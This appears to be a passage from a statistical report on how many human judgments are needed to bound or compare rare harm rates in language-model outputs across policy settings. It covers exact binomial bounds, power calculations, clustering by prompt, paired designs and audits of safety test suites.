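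Most of that improvement came from the prior. At the old agent's rate, 167 patients would show no reaction about 78% of the time, so the clean record was weak evidence. But the fitted prior, with a = 0.042, puts most of its probability very close to zero. It gives more than a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below 1 in 100 million, which is a strong assumption about a drug that few patients have taken. A developer who uses an informative prior for a spot check should look at how much probability it puts on very low rates, as well as at its mean and upper end.

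Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, so the bound looked cautious but made the disorder seem less likely than the 5.3% implied by the average rate under a prior based on expert advice. Similarly, if a developer uses the upper bound for quantile 0.2 as its actual harm rate, the additional harm from moving to quantile 0.1 will look too small. The bound is suitable for comparing one setting with a fixed limit, but estimates of expected harm should use an average over the plausible rates.

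### When reviewers find a few harms

The same method works when the count is not zero. If reviewers find one harm, the equation has to include the chance of finding exactly one, so it becomes

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

One observed harm gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 4.7/n, two give about 6.3/n, and three give about 7.8/n. These Clopper–Pearson bounds are called exact because they come directly from the binomial distribution.

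Engineers use the same calculation to show that a product is reliable. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives an example in which a test of 250 units with 3 failures demonstrates 96.9% reliability with 95% confidence. The corresponding failure rate is 7.8/250, or 3.1%.

For a limit of 1 harm in 1,000 outputs, a developer can approve a setting after finding no harms in 2,995 outputs or at most one harm in 4,742 outputs. The developer must choose between these rules before the review starts. Suppose the developer plans to review 2,995 outputs, finds one harm, and then extends the sample to 4,742 in the hope of finding no more. A setting exactly at the limit could then pass at either sample size, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

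### The cost of demanding a clean sheet

Like Kaur's 299-prompt test, a rule that requires 2,995 clean outputs rejects many good settings. Quantile 0.2, whose harm rate is half the limit of 1 in 1,000, would pass only 22% of the time. Even the base policy, whose harm rate is a tenth of the limit, would fail about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a setting needs a harm rate of about 0.75 in 10,000, or about one-thirteenth of the limit.

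Allowing a few harms makes good settings more likely to pass the test, but it requires a larger sample. Under every plan in this table, a setting with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Harms allowed | Outputs to review | Chance that quantile 0.2 passes | Harms per 10,000 at which a setting passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 1.7 |
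| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 3.0 |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | 5.1 |

Under the last plan, reviewers read about 19,440 outputs, and the developer approves the setting if the reviewers find 12 harms or fewer. A setting at the limit would produce 19.4 harms on average, so a count of 12 or fewer would be unusual. Quantile 0.2 would produce 9.7 on average and usually pass. The plan requires about six and a half times as much reading as the clean-sheet test, but no plan with fewer outputs gives quantile 0.2 an 80% chance of passing.

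The right plan therefore depends on how safe the developer expects the setting to be. If the true rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, the clean-sheet test needs relatively few judgments and the setting will pass about 97% of the time. If the rate is probably near half the limit, the setting will most likely fail the clean-sheet test and the review will be wasted. ASTM similarly lists three plans that all demonstrate 95% reliability with 90% confidence, allowing 6 failures in 209 units, 9 in 282 or 16 in 450. It notes that the smaller samples are more economical, but advises considering the capability of the process when choosing a plan.

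### How far a clean sheet should shift belief

Kaur calculates how often a model would produce a clean sheet at different harm rates and sample sizes, assuming independent trials:

| Harm rate | 250 outputs | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 5,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
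| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A high percentage means that a clean sheet is what the developer should expect even if the model has that harm rate. But a low percentage is not enough to show that the model is safer, because a clean sheet may also be unlikely at the rate the developer hopes for. Kaur therefore compares the two chances. If p₁ is an unacceptable harm rate and p₀ an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio for a clean sheet is

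$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of p₁ against p₀ by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is near 1, observing zero harms barely changes the odds. With 520 outputs and rates of 10 and 5 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a developer who began at even odds would still assign the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

With 2,995 outputs, the ratio for the same two rates is about 0.22. Finding no harms in that many outputs meets the 5% standard for a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 4.5. A factor of 20 would require the alternative to be a system that almost never does harm. Kaur calculates that a tenfold shift takes 4,602 harmless outputs when the rates are 10 and 5 in 10,000, and 46,049 when they are 1 and 0.5 in 10,000. The size of the shift to require depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.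 If the developer can check at most 100,000 outputs, finding no harms cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate, p₁, when p₁ is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of p₁.

A single harm can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean sheet. The likelihood ratio for exactly one harm is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

Kaur shows that when p₀ is half of p₁, zero harms and one harm in a sample of n outputs carry equal evidence at a p₁ of about 0.69/n, or 13 in 10,000 for a sample of 520. One harm is stronger evidence at lower rates, and zero harms is stronger at higher rates. For rates of 10 and 5 in 10,000, the two results carry equal evidence when the sample is about 693 outputs.

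Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate, observing no harms is stronger evidence than observing one. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread. Once p₁ is more than twice the crossing rate, one harm is fewer than the higher rate predicts, so observing one also favors the lower rate. In Kaur's main example, with rates of 1% and 0.5% and 520 prompts, both results favor the lower rate, and observing no harms favors it more strongly. The two results favor different rates, with no harms being the stronger evidence, only when p₁ is between the crossing rate and twice that rate.

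The clean-sheet test can be wasteful. If reviewers find one harm in 2,995 outputs, the developer has to reject the setting, even though that result is about 2.2 times as likely if the harm rate is 5 in 10,000 as it is if the rate is 10 in 10,000.

The comparison changes if the developer wants to know whether the system can produce a certain harm at all. One reproducible example is then nearly conclusive, provided that false alarms are rare. Kaur points out that observing no harms is almost no evidence on this question, because a system that can do the harm but seldom does would probably give the same result.

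### Clean sheets at two settings

Finding no harm in samples from two settings doesn't show that the settings are equally safe, so it doesn't justify choosing between them on performance alone. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs at quantile 0.2 and 1,000 at quantile 0.1, which performs better. If the true rates of harm are 5 and 10 in 10,000 respectively, the reviewers will find no harm in either sample about 22% of the time. Each sample would then give an upper bound of 30 in 10,000, so either setting could be worse than the other by several times the true difference.

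Reading more carefully or calculating a better statistic would not help. When the samples are the same size, the chance that both are clean is approximately

$$e^{-n(p_a + p_b)}$$

where p_a and p_b are the two harm rates. Only their sum matters. Two settings that both do harm in 7.5 of 10,000 outputs would produce a pair of clean sheets just as often as settings with rates of 5 and 10. The result is evidence that the total is low, but for any given total it carries practically no information about how the harm divides between the settings.

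Finding no harms at quantile 0.1 can limit how far its harm rate exceeds the rate at quantile 0.2. If the rate at quantile 0.1 is below 4 in 10,000, the excess must also be below 4 in 10,000, whatever the rate at quantile 0.2 is. Showing this takes 7,488 outputs at quantile 0.1, all without harm, and none at quantile 0.2. The method works only if quantile 0.1, the looser setting, is very safe. At its worst-case rate of 10 in 10,000, the chance of finding no harms in 7,488 outputs is less than 1 in 1,000, and even at the base policy's rate it is only 47%. To learn which of two settings does more harm, reviewers have to read enough outputs to find some harms.

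## How many judgments it takes to tell two settings apart

To show that quantile 0.1 does more harm than quantile 0.2, reviewers have to judge enough outputs from both settings to distinguish the difference in harm from chance. With harm rates of 10 and 5 in 10,000, that takes about 37,100 judgments at each setting, or roughly 74,000 in all. The standard formula used for this estimate works well here but becomes unreliable when the samples contain only a few harms.

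### The sample-size formula

Suppose two settings have harm rates p₁ and p₂, and reviewers judge n independent outputs from each. The number needed per setting is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The term in square brackets measures the noise. A single 0-or-1 verdict has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference between the two observed rates is the bracketed term divided by n. The standard error is the square root of that variance.

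The two z values add up to the number of standard errors the true difference must span. A one-sided 5% test counts a difference as real only if the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors (z_α). If the true difference equaled that threshold, the observed difference would exceed it only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires a true difference 0.842 standard errors larger (z_power). Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to the total of 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

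In the running example, the squared sum of the z values is 6.18, the bracket is 0.0014988 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so n is about 37,100 per setting. A two-sided test, which would also detect more harm at the tighter setting, uses a z_α of 1.960 and needs about 47,100. The one-sided test needs about 51,300 if power is raised to 90%.

Smaller differences take many more judgments to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 9 harms in 10,000 from 5 takes about 54,100 judgments per setting, and telling 6 from 5 takes about 680,000.

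This table gives the judgments needed per setting for other harm rates and ratios:

| Harms per 10,000 at the tighter setting | Looser setting does 2 times the harm | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370,900 | 46,400 | 16,800 |
| 5 | 37,100 | 4,630 | 1,670 |
| 50 | 3,680 | 450 | 160 |

Harm at quantile 0.1 cannot be more than twice as common as at quantile 0.2, so the last two columns apply only to settings that are further apart. For example, comparing quantile 0.1 with the base policy, at rates of 10 and 1 in 10,000, takes only about 8,400 judgments per sample. That comparison would show that quantile 0.1 adds harm, but not whether quantile 0.2 adds less.

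### Counting harms instead of outputs

When harms are rare, the bracket in the formula is almost exactly p₁ + p₂. If R is the ratio of the higher rate to the lower, the formula then gives the expected number of harms in the two samples together:

$$n(p_1+p_2) \approx (z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\left(\frac{R+1}{R-1}\right)^2$$

Detecting a doubling of the harm rate takes about 56 harms, whether they occur once in a hundred outputs or once in a million. A fivefold difference takes about 14 and a tenfold difference about 9, but a 50% increase takes about 155. When harms are rarer, the only change is that reviewers have to read more outputs to find the same number.

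The same idea gives a simple test. Suppose the samples are equal in size and reviewers find T harms in total. If the settings are equally harmful, each harm is as likely to come from one as from the other, so the split follows the binomial distribution for T tosses of a fair coin. If the looser setting does twice the harm, each harm has a two-thirds chance of coming from it. With 56 harms, the difference is significant in a one-sided 5% test if at least 35 come from the looser setting. Statisticians call this a conditional test because it treats the total as fixed. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces it to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski.

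The conditional test needs at least five harms to tell two settings apart. If the settings were equally harmful, four harms would all come from the looser one 6.25% of the time, which is too often for a one-sided 5% test, while five would all come from it 3.1% of the time. So five harms are enough only if all of them come from the looser setting, and a two-sided test needs at least six. Even when the looser setting does twice the harm, five harms all come from it only 13% of the time.

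With 1,000 outputs at each setting, the running example produces an average of 1.5 harms across both settings, and the conditional test detects the difference about 0.2% of the time. Reviewers would have to read about 4,500 outputs per setting to have an 80% chance of finding at least five harms, and those harms would usually still be split too evenly between the settings for the test to detect a difference.

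### When the normal approximation fails

The sample-size formula approximates the distribution of the difference between the two observed rates with a bell curve, which is reasonable with 56 harms but poor with five. Vorburger and Munoz (2009), in *Approximations to Power When Comparing Two Small Independent Proportions*, compared several such approximations with Fisher's exact test, a version of the conditional test for samples of any size. With 30 observations per group and rates of 7.5% and 0.1%, one approximation gave a power of 60%, but the exact power was 6%. Fisher's test needs at least five events in the first group to detect a difference in this case, and a group of 30 with a 7.5% rate seldom has that many.

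Correcting the approximations for whole-number counts made them more accurate. With 300 observations per group and rates of 2% and 0.1%, the exact power was 62%. The uncorrected approximations gave 74% and 86%, and the corrected ones gave 58% and 66%. Vorburger and Munoz recommend one corrected formula for all samples of 1,500 or more, but they tested it on rates of 1% and above for the larger group. A sample of 1,500 outputs at quantile 0.1 contains 1.5 harms on average, so their threshold doesn't apply here. The expected number of harms is a better guide to the formula's accuracy than the number of outputs.

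For the middle row of the table above, Fisher's test has a power of about 77% for a doubling, 76% for a fivefold difference and 75% for a tenfold one, slightly short of the intended 80%. Reading roughly a tenth more outputs raises the power to 80%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson likewise calculated that, for a doubling, the conditional test reaches 80% power with 60 expected events but not with 54. In the running example, 60 harms correspond to 40,000 outputs per setting.

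### Choosing an exact test

Because counts are whole numbers, Fisher's test usually raises a false alarm less often than the permitted 5%, and it loses some power as a result. Unconditional tests recover part of that power by treating the total number of harms as random. One is Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's E-test, which estimates the common harm rate from the data and then calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large.

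In their example, a buyer of clover seed finds no weed seeds in a sample taken before shipping and three in a sample taken on arrival. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates are equal, is 0.25 under the conditional test and 0.088 under the E-test. With samples of the same size, the one-sided values are half of these, so a split of 3 to 0 is significant at 5% under the one-sided E-test. The five-harm minimum therefore applies to the conditional test but not to every test. Three harms to none is still weak evidence, since that split is only about 2.4 times as likely if one rate is double the other as it is if the rates are equal.

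The E-test saves less when there are more events. In an example with two fleets of aircraft, where one component fails twice as often as the other, an approximate published plan used 2,925 flying hours to aim for 90% power, but its actual power was 88.9%. To reach 90%, the conditional test needs 3,039 hours and the E-test needs 2,829. The E-test occasionally exceeds its stated false-alarm rate slightly.

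Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, conclude that no single method has every desirable property. They recommend Fisher's test for quick calculation and a particular unconditional test for more power. If a strict limit on false alarms isn't essential, they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. A badly chosen unconditional test can have less power than Fisher's, according to *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025).

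In small samples, adding an observation can also lower the power of an exact test. Fay and Hunsberger give a case in which adding one observation to a group of seven lowered the power from 61.9% to 53.7%. A developer should therefore calculate the power of its specific plan, particularly if the plan relies on only a few harms.

The developer also has to choose the test before seeing the counts. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000, which is close to comparing the base policy with quantile 0.2. The standard routine in the statistics program R gives a two-sided p-value of 0.042, but doubling the one-sided p-value, another common definition, gives 0.061, so the difference is significant at 5% only by the first method. A developer who could choose the method after seeing the results would have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

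### Kaur's audit of eight safety test suites

Kaur also checked whether eight existing safety test suites are large enough to tell the assumed harm rates of 1% and 0.5% apart, by simulating 8,000 pairs of results for each suite and applying a test based on the normal approximation. None of the suites reached 80% power. The text gives figures for four:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
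|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

At an assumed harm rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

The audit measures only sample size. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite and says that the results don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim.

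The figures would be lower with Fisher's exact test. At XSTest's size, the two models would produce fewer than four harms between them on average, and the test would detect the difference about 4% of the time. At the rates in the running example, it would detect the difference only about 2% of the time, even with SafetyBench's 2,100 prompts per setting.

### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

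With 1,000 outputs per setting, a non-significant result gives a developer little reason to use the looser setting. The conditional test gives that result 99.8% of the time when quantile 0.1 does twice the harm and almost always when the settings are equal, so it barely changes the odds between the two. If the check has the full 80% power, a non-significant result has a probability of 20% when the harm is doubled and about 95% when the settings are equal. It then favors equality by a factor of nearly five, which is useful but not conclusive.

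Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran into this problem even with an unusually large set of human labels. They built a filter to stop a story-writing model from introducing injuries. They trained four versions, three of them partly on examples people wrote to fool the filter. Contractors then labeled 100,033 ordinary story snippets. Two people judged each one, and a third broke ties. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447 snippets with injuries.

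The researchers took the similar results as a sign that the extra training hadn't affected performance on ordinary stories. The miss counts are too small to show this. If two versions had missed three and two injuries in separate samples of this size, the 95% upper bound on the ratio of their miss rates would be about 12. The four versions judged the same snippets, which changes the calculation, but five misses still aren't strong evidence. Ziegler and colleagues describe random sampling as a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

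### Testing for non-inferiority

A developer who wants to show that the looser setting is safe enough can use a non-inferiority test. The developer assumes that the looser setting's harm rate exceeds the tighter one's by at least some margin M, unless the data rule this out. To check, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the difference in harm rates and accepts the looser setting if the limit is below M. A small sample raises this limit and makes the test harder to pass, whereas in an ordinary comparison a small sample makes the settings look alike.

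The developer has to state the margin before the review. In the earlier pricing example, quantile 0.1 broke even at 2 extra harms per 10,000 outputs, so 2 in 10,000 is a natural margin. In the running example, a margin of 5 in 10,000 would be pointless because the quantile guarantee already rules out any larger excess.

The sample-size formula needs one change, with the distance between the margin and the true difference in the denominator:

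$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\left(M-(p_1-p_2)\right)^2}$$

Suppose both settings have a true harm rate of 5 in 10,000 outputs. With a margin of 2 in 10,000, the test needs about 154,500 judgments per setting, more than four times as many as it takes to detect the doubling. Each sample would contain about 77 harms, and quantile 0.1 would pass with up to about 10 more harms than quantile 0.2. If quantile 0.1 were actually worse by 1 in 10,000, the test would need about 680,000 judgments per setting, because the true difference would be halfway to the margin.

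Standard software can do this calculation. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* documents a test by Farrington and Manning that can start from the assumption of a nonzero difference. The test calculates the standard error from the pair of rates that best fits the data while differing by exactly the margin. Like the formula, it relies on the normal approximation, so it works better for samples with dozens of harms than for those with a handful.

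### Three or more settings

Developers often have more than two candidates. Suppose they add quantile 0.5, whose worst-case harm rate is 2 in 10,000. Three settings make three pairs, and testing each pair at 5% raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so developers test each pair at 1.67%. Telling quantile 0.1 from quantile 0.2 then takes about 52,900 judgments per setting, 43% more than before.

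Holm's method controls the same error with a little more power. It tests the smallest p-value at 1.67%, the next at 2.5% and the last at 5%, and stops at the first failure. The developer can instead fix the order of the tests in advance and run each at the full 5%, again stopping at the first failure. Starting with quantiles 0.5 and 0.1 makes sense because their rates are furthest apart and about 11,600 judgments per setting are enough to separate them.

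If the developer assumes that harm rises steadily as the setting loosens, a trend test can compare all the settings at once. The usual one, the Cochran–Armitage test, gives each setting a score and checks whether harms are more frequent at higher scores. With scores of 2, 5 and 10 for the three quantiles, matching their worst-case rates, the test needs about 11,300 judgments per setting.

The trend test takes about 34,000 judgments in total, while comparing only the two outer settings takes about 23,200 and tests nearly the same thing. The trend test is more useful when reviewers will read outputs from every setting anyway. A significant trend doesn't show that any two neighboring settings differ, so it can't by itself justify choosing quantile 0.2 over quantile 0.1.

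The assumption of a steady rise can fail too, since a looser setting sometimes does less harm. If the middle setting were the worst and the outer two were equal, the trend test would be very unlikely to detect the problem.

### Human judgments at different KL or quantile settings

There seems to be no published study in which people judged rare harms at several KL or quantile settings. The closest is the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, but its participants judged overall quality.

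More recent work has replaced human judges with AI models. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms at several KL penalty weights, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge answered 64 queries per dataset at each weight, but it saw every pair of outputs in both orders, so there were only 32 distinct pairs. Even the 80% intervals were wide. The experiment also compared the algorithms at each weight and did not compare one weight with another.

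In one experiment, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* avoids sampling error in the harm rate by defining bad outputs with a list of words and calculating their total probability directly from the model. The paper also notes that once training with a KL penalty has reached the best possible balance of reward and penalty, any further cut in the probability of bad outputs must make that balance worse. A direct calculation can detect differences far too small for reviewers to find, but it works only when a simple rule can identify every harmful output.

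People have done this much reading before. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors made more than 200,000 judgments for a single test set, over two and a half times as many as the running example needs.

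## Which prompts are judged and what counts as independent

The 37,100 judgments per setting in the running example are enough only if the outputs are independent, as they are when each output answers a different, randomly chosen prompt. Developers often have fewer prompts than that and sample several outputs for each.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs at quantile 0.1 are harmful, but only 1 prompt in 100 is risky, and each risky prompt produces a harmful output a tenth of the time. Reviewers who read one output from each of 1,000 prompts will find no harm about 37% of the time. If they instead read ten outputs from each of 100 prompts, they will find the same number of harmful outputs on average, but they will find none about 52% of the time. A set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no risky prompts, in which case reading more outputs from those prompts cannot reveal the harm.

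### The design effect

Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same prompt, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Each verdict has variance p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate. The total for m outputs from one prompt has m of these variances, plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

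Independent outputs would give only m·p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur works through two cases with ρ = 0.1. Ten outputs per prompt give a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With 25 outputs per prompt, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size falls to about 294. In the running example, the comparison would need about 70,500 judgments per setting with ten outputs per prompt and 126,100 with 25.

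For a rare harm, even a correlation of 0.1 means that a prompt that has produced one harmful output is much more likely to produce another. At quantile 0.1, an average output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, but if one output from a prompt is harmful, the next from that prompt has about a 1 in 10 chance. The example with 1 risky prompt in 100 has almost exactly this correlation. If the same amount of harm were spread evenly over a tenth of the prompts, ρ would be about 0.009, and ten outputs per prompt would have a design effect of only 1.08.

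Reading more outputs per prompt (raising m) increases the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is the number of prompts divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, 100 prompts can never give an effective sample size above 1,000. A developer with plenty of prompts should therefore take one output from each.

### Clustering in real evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much a test's standard error grows after allowing for questions that share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was about three times as large, a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

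Prompts made from the same template can be far from independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied math problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, compared with only about 0.037 between programming tasks from the same code repository. These correlations are for correct answers, which are common, so a developer can't use them to predict ρ for rare harms.

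Safety tests have the same structure. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models disclose dangerous biomedical information, has 480 prompts, all variants of 24 scenarios. It calculates one disclosure rate per scenario and compares models on those 24 rates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), however, finds that evaluators rarely use appropriate statistical methods for repeated answers to the same item.

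If a developer draws prompts one at a time at random from all traffic, the draws are independent even if many users ask nearly the same thing. The design effect arises when someone picks a template, user or conversation and then takes several outputs from it. Qiu illustrates this with 500 math problems grouped by subject and difficulty. The groups explained much of the variation in scores (ρ = 0.40), but ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 99% of the time as long as every sample had the same mix of groups.

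### Upper bounds when outputs share prompts

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial bound, because the bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while an effective sample size is usually a fraction and describes only the variance. The number of harms can also become a fraction. With a design effect of 1.9, three harms in 1,000 outputs would become about 1.6 harms in 526.

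A beta-binomial model deals with the dependence directly. It gives each prompt its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and treats the outputs from that prompt as independent at that rate. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) shows that the variance of the count then has the design effect built in, with ρ = 1/(1 + a + b). The chance that all m outputs from one prompt are harmless is

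$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-p)\kappa+j}{\kappa+j}, \qquad \kappa = a+b = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

a formula that *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) uses in a study of childcare enrollment. To find the 95% upper bound after a clean sheet, the developer raises this chance to the power of the number of prompts, sets the result to 5% and solves for p.

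With ρ = 0.1, the bounds for 1,000 harmless outputs are:

| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Binomial bound, ignoring clustering | Binomial bound with effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 30 in 10,000 | 57 in 10,000 | 43 in 10,000 |
| 40 × 25 | 30 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 | 61 in 10,000 |

Ignoring the clustering makes the system look too safe. Using the effective sample size overcorrects, because much of the extra variance comes from the occasional prompt that produces several harms at once, and this affects the chance of finding no harm less than it affects the variance.

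The beta-binomial bound still depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from a sample in which reviewers found no harms. If each prompt led to harm either every time or never, ten outputs from a prompt would be no more informative than one, and the bound for 100 prompts would be 295 in 10,000. The developer should estimate ρ from earlier data in which reviewers found harms, or report the bound for several plausible values of ρ.

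The usual corrections for clustering also fail when there are few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which each group of questions had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In small samples, clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. When reviewers find no harms, the ordinary standard error is zero, and the clustered one is too.

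Qiu tried a different correction, which resamples whole templates or repositories from the test results. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the tasks came from one repository, because there was no other repository to resample. Ordinary intervals that were widened using a ρ estimated from earlier results did better, covering the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the clustered tests. For a rare harm, though, the earlier results would have to contain enough instances of it to estimate ρ.

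### Claude 2 and the unit of analysis

Kaur uses the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, to show why the choice of unit matters. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. According to the card, in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the unit is the prompt, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

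However, users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. Dividing the 4 harmful prompts by the 1,640 responses would give the lowest of these rates. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which Kaur reads as a sign that harm recurred on the same prompts.

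Counting harm per prompt or per response can change a comparison between models. Suppose one model gives a single harmful response on each of four prompts, and another gives five on each of the same four. They have the same harm rate per prompt, but the second has five times the rate per response. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* says the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal set of harmful prompts. Readers need to know the unit to interpret that ratio.

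The per-response rate measures the risk when someone asks once. The "any of five" rate measures the risk when an attacker submits the same prompt five times and needs only one harmful response. If a tenth of the responses to a prompt are harmful, that attacker succeeds about 41% of the time. The "any of five" rate is harder to put error bars on. When Qiu counted a math problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals covered the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.

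A developer can preserve both options by recording the number of harmful responses for each prompt, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) does with five responses per prompt. To estimate the per-response rate, the developer averages each prompt's share of harmful responses and calculates the standard error from the variation between prompts. Miller warns that pooling all the responses as if they were separate questions gives the wrong standard error.

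### Running both settings on the same prompts

When a developer compares two settings, giving both the same prompts ensures that neither gets a riskier set by chance. If both outputs for a prompt are harmful, or both harmless, the prompt favors neither setting, so the coin-toss test uses only the prompts where the outcomes differ. Statisticians call this version McNemar's test.

Suppose reviewers judge one output from each setting on 10,000 prompts and find 10 harms at quantile 0.1 and 5 at quantile 0.2. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the harms fall on the same prompts:

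| Outcome on a prompt | Harms scattered | Harms recur |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful at both settings | 0 | 5 |
| Harmful only at quantile 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful only at quantile 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless at both settings | 9,985 | 9,990 |

If the harms are scattered across prompts, 10 of the 15 prompts that differ count against quantile 0.1. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven against quantile 0.1 about 15% of the time, so the result is not significant. If the harms recur on the same prompts, only five prompts differ and all five count against quantile 0.1, which is just enough for a significant result even though the totals are the same in both cases.

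Judging the same prompts at both settings saves the most when every prompt that leads to harm at quantile 0.2 also does so at quantile 0.1. Reviewers would then need about 13,400 prompts for 80% power, or 26,900 judgments in total instead of 74,000. Real savings are likely to be much smaller. If ρ is 0.1 at quantile 0.2 and every prompt's risk doubles at quantile 0.1, a prompt that led to harm at 0.2 will do so again at 0.1 only about 20% of the time. Pairing then reduces the number of judgments by about 13%. If harms are scattered almost at random, pairing saves almost nothing.

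Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free", and it is one third in one of his examples. That example uses continuous scores without sampling noise, whereas a single verdict on a rare harm is mostly noise. Pairing is still worth doing because it needs no extra judgments and rarely hurts, but a developer shouldn't plan a smaller sample without evidence that harms recur.

### Prompts the sample does not represent

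A spot check bounds the harm rate only for the kinds of prompt it samples. Suppose reviewers find no harm in 2,995 independent outputs, which puts the rate for those kinds of prompt below 10 in 10,000, but 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the sample. If all of those requests led to harm, they would add 100 harmful outputs per 10,000, and the overall rate could be as high as about 110 in 10,000. Reading more outputs from the original prompts would lower the 10 but not the 100.

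Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with language models. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by word frequencies and then by a neural network's representation of each prompt. The test prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their average similarity to the user queries was roughly a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

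This is good evidence that the test sets don't resemble ordinary traffic, as expected for prompts written to provoke harm. Part of the gap may reflect how varied user queries are, because a varied collection has low average similarity to almost anything. Kaur also calculated distances between the whole distributions, and the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the user queries. None of these figures measures how much the harm rate differs.

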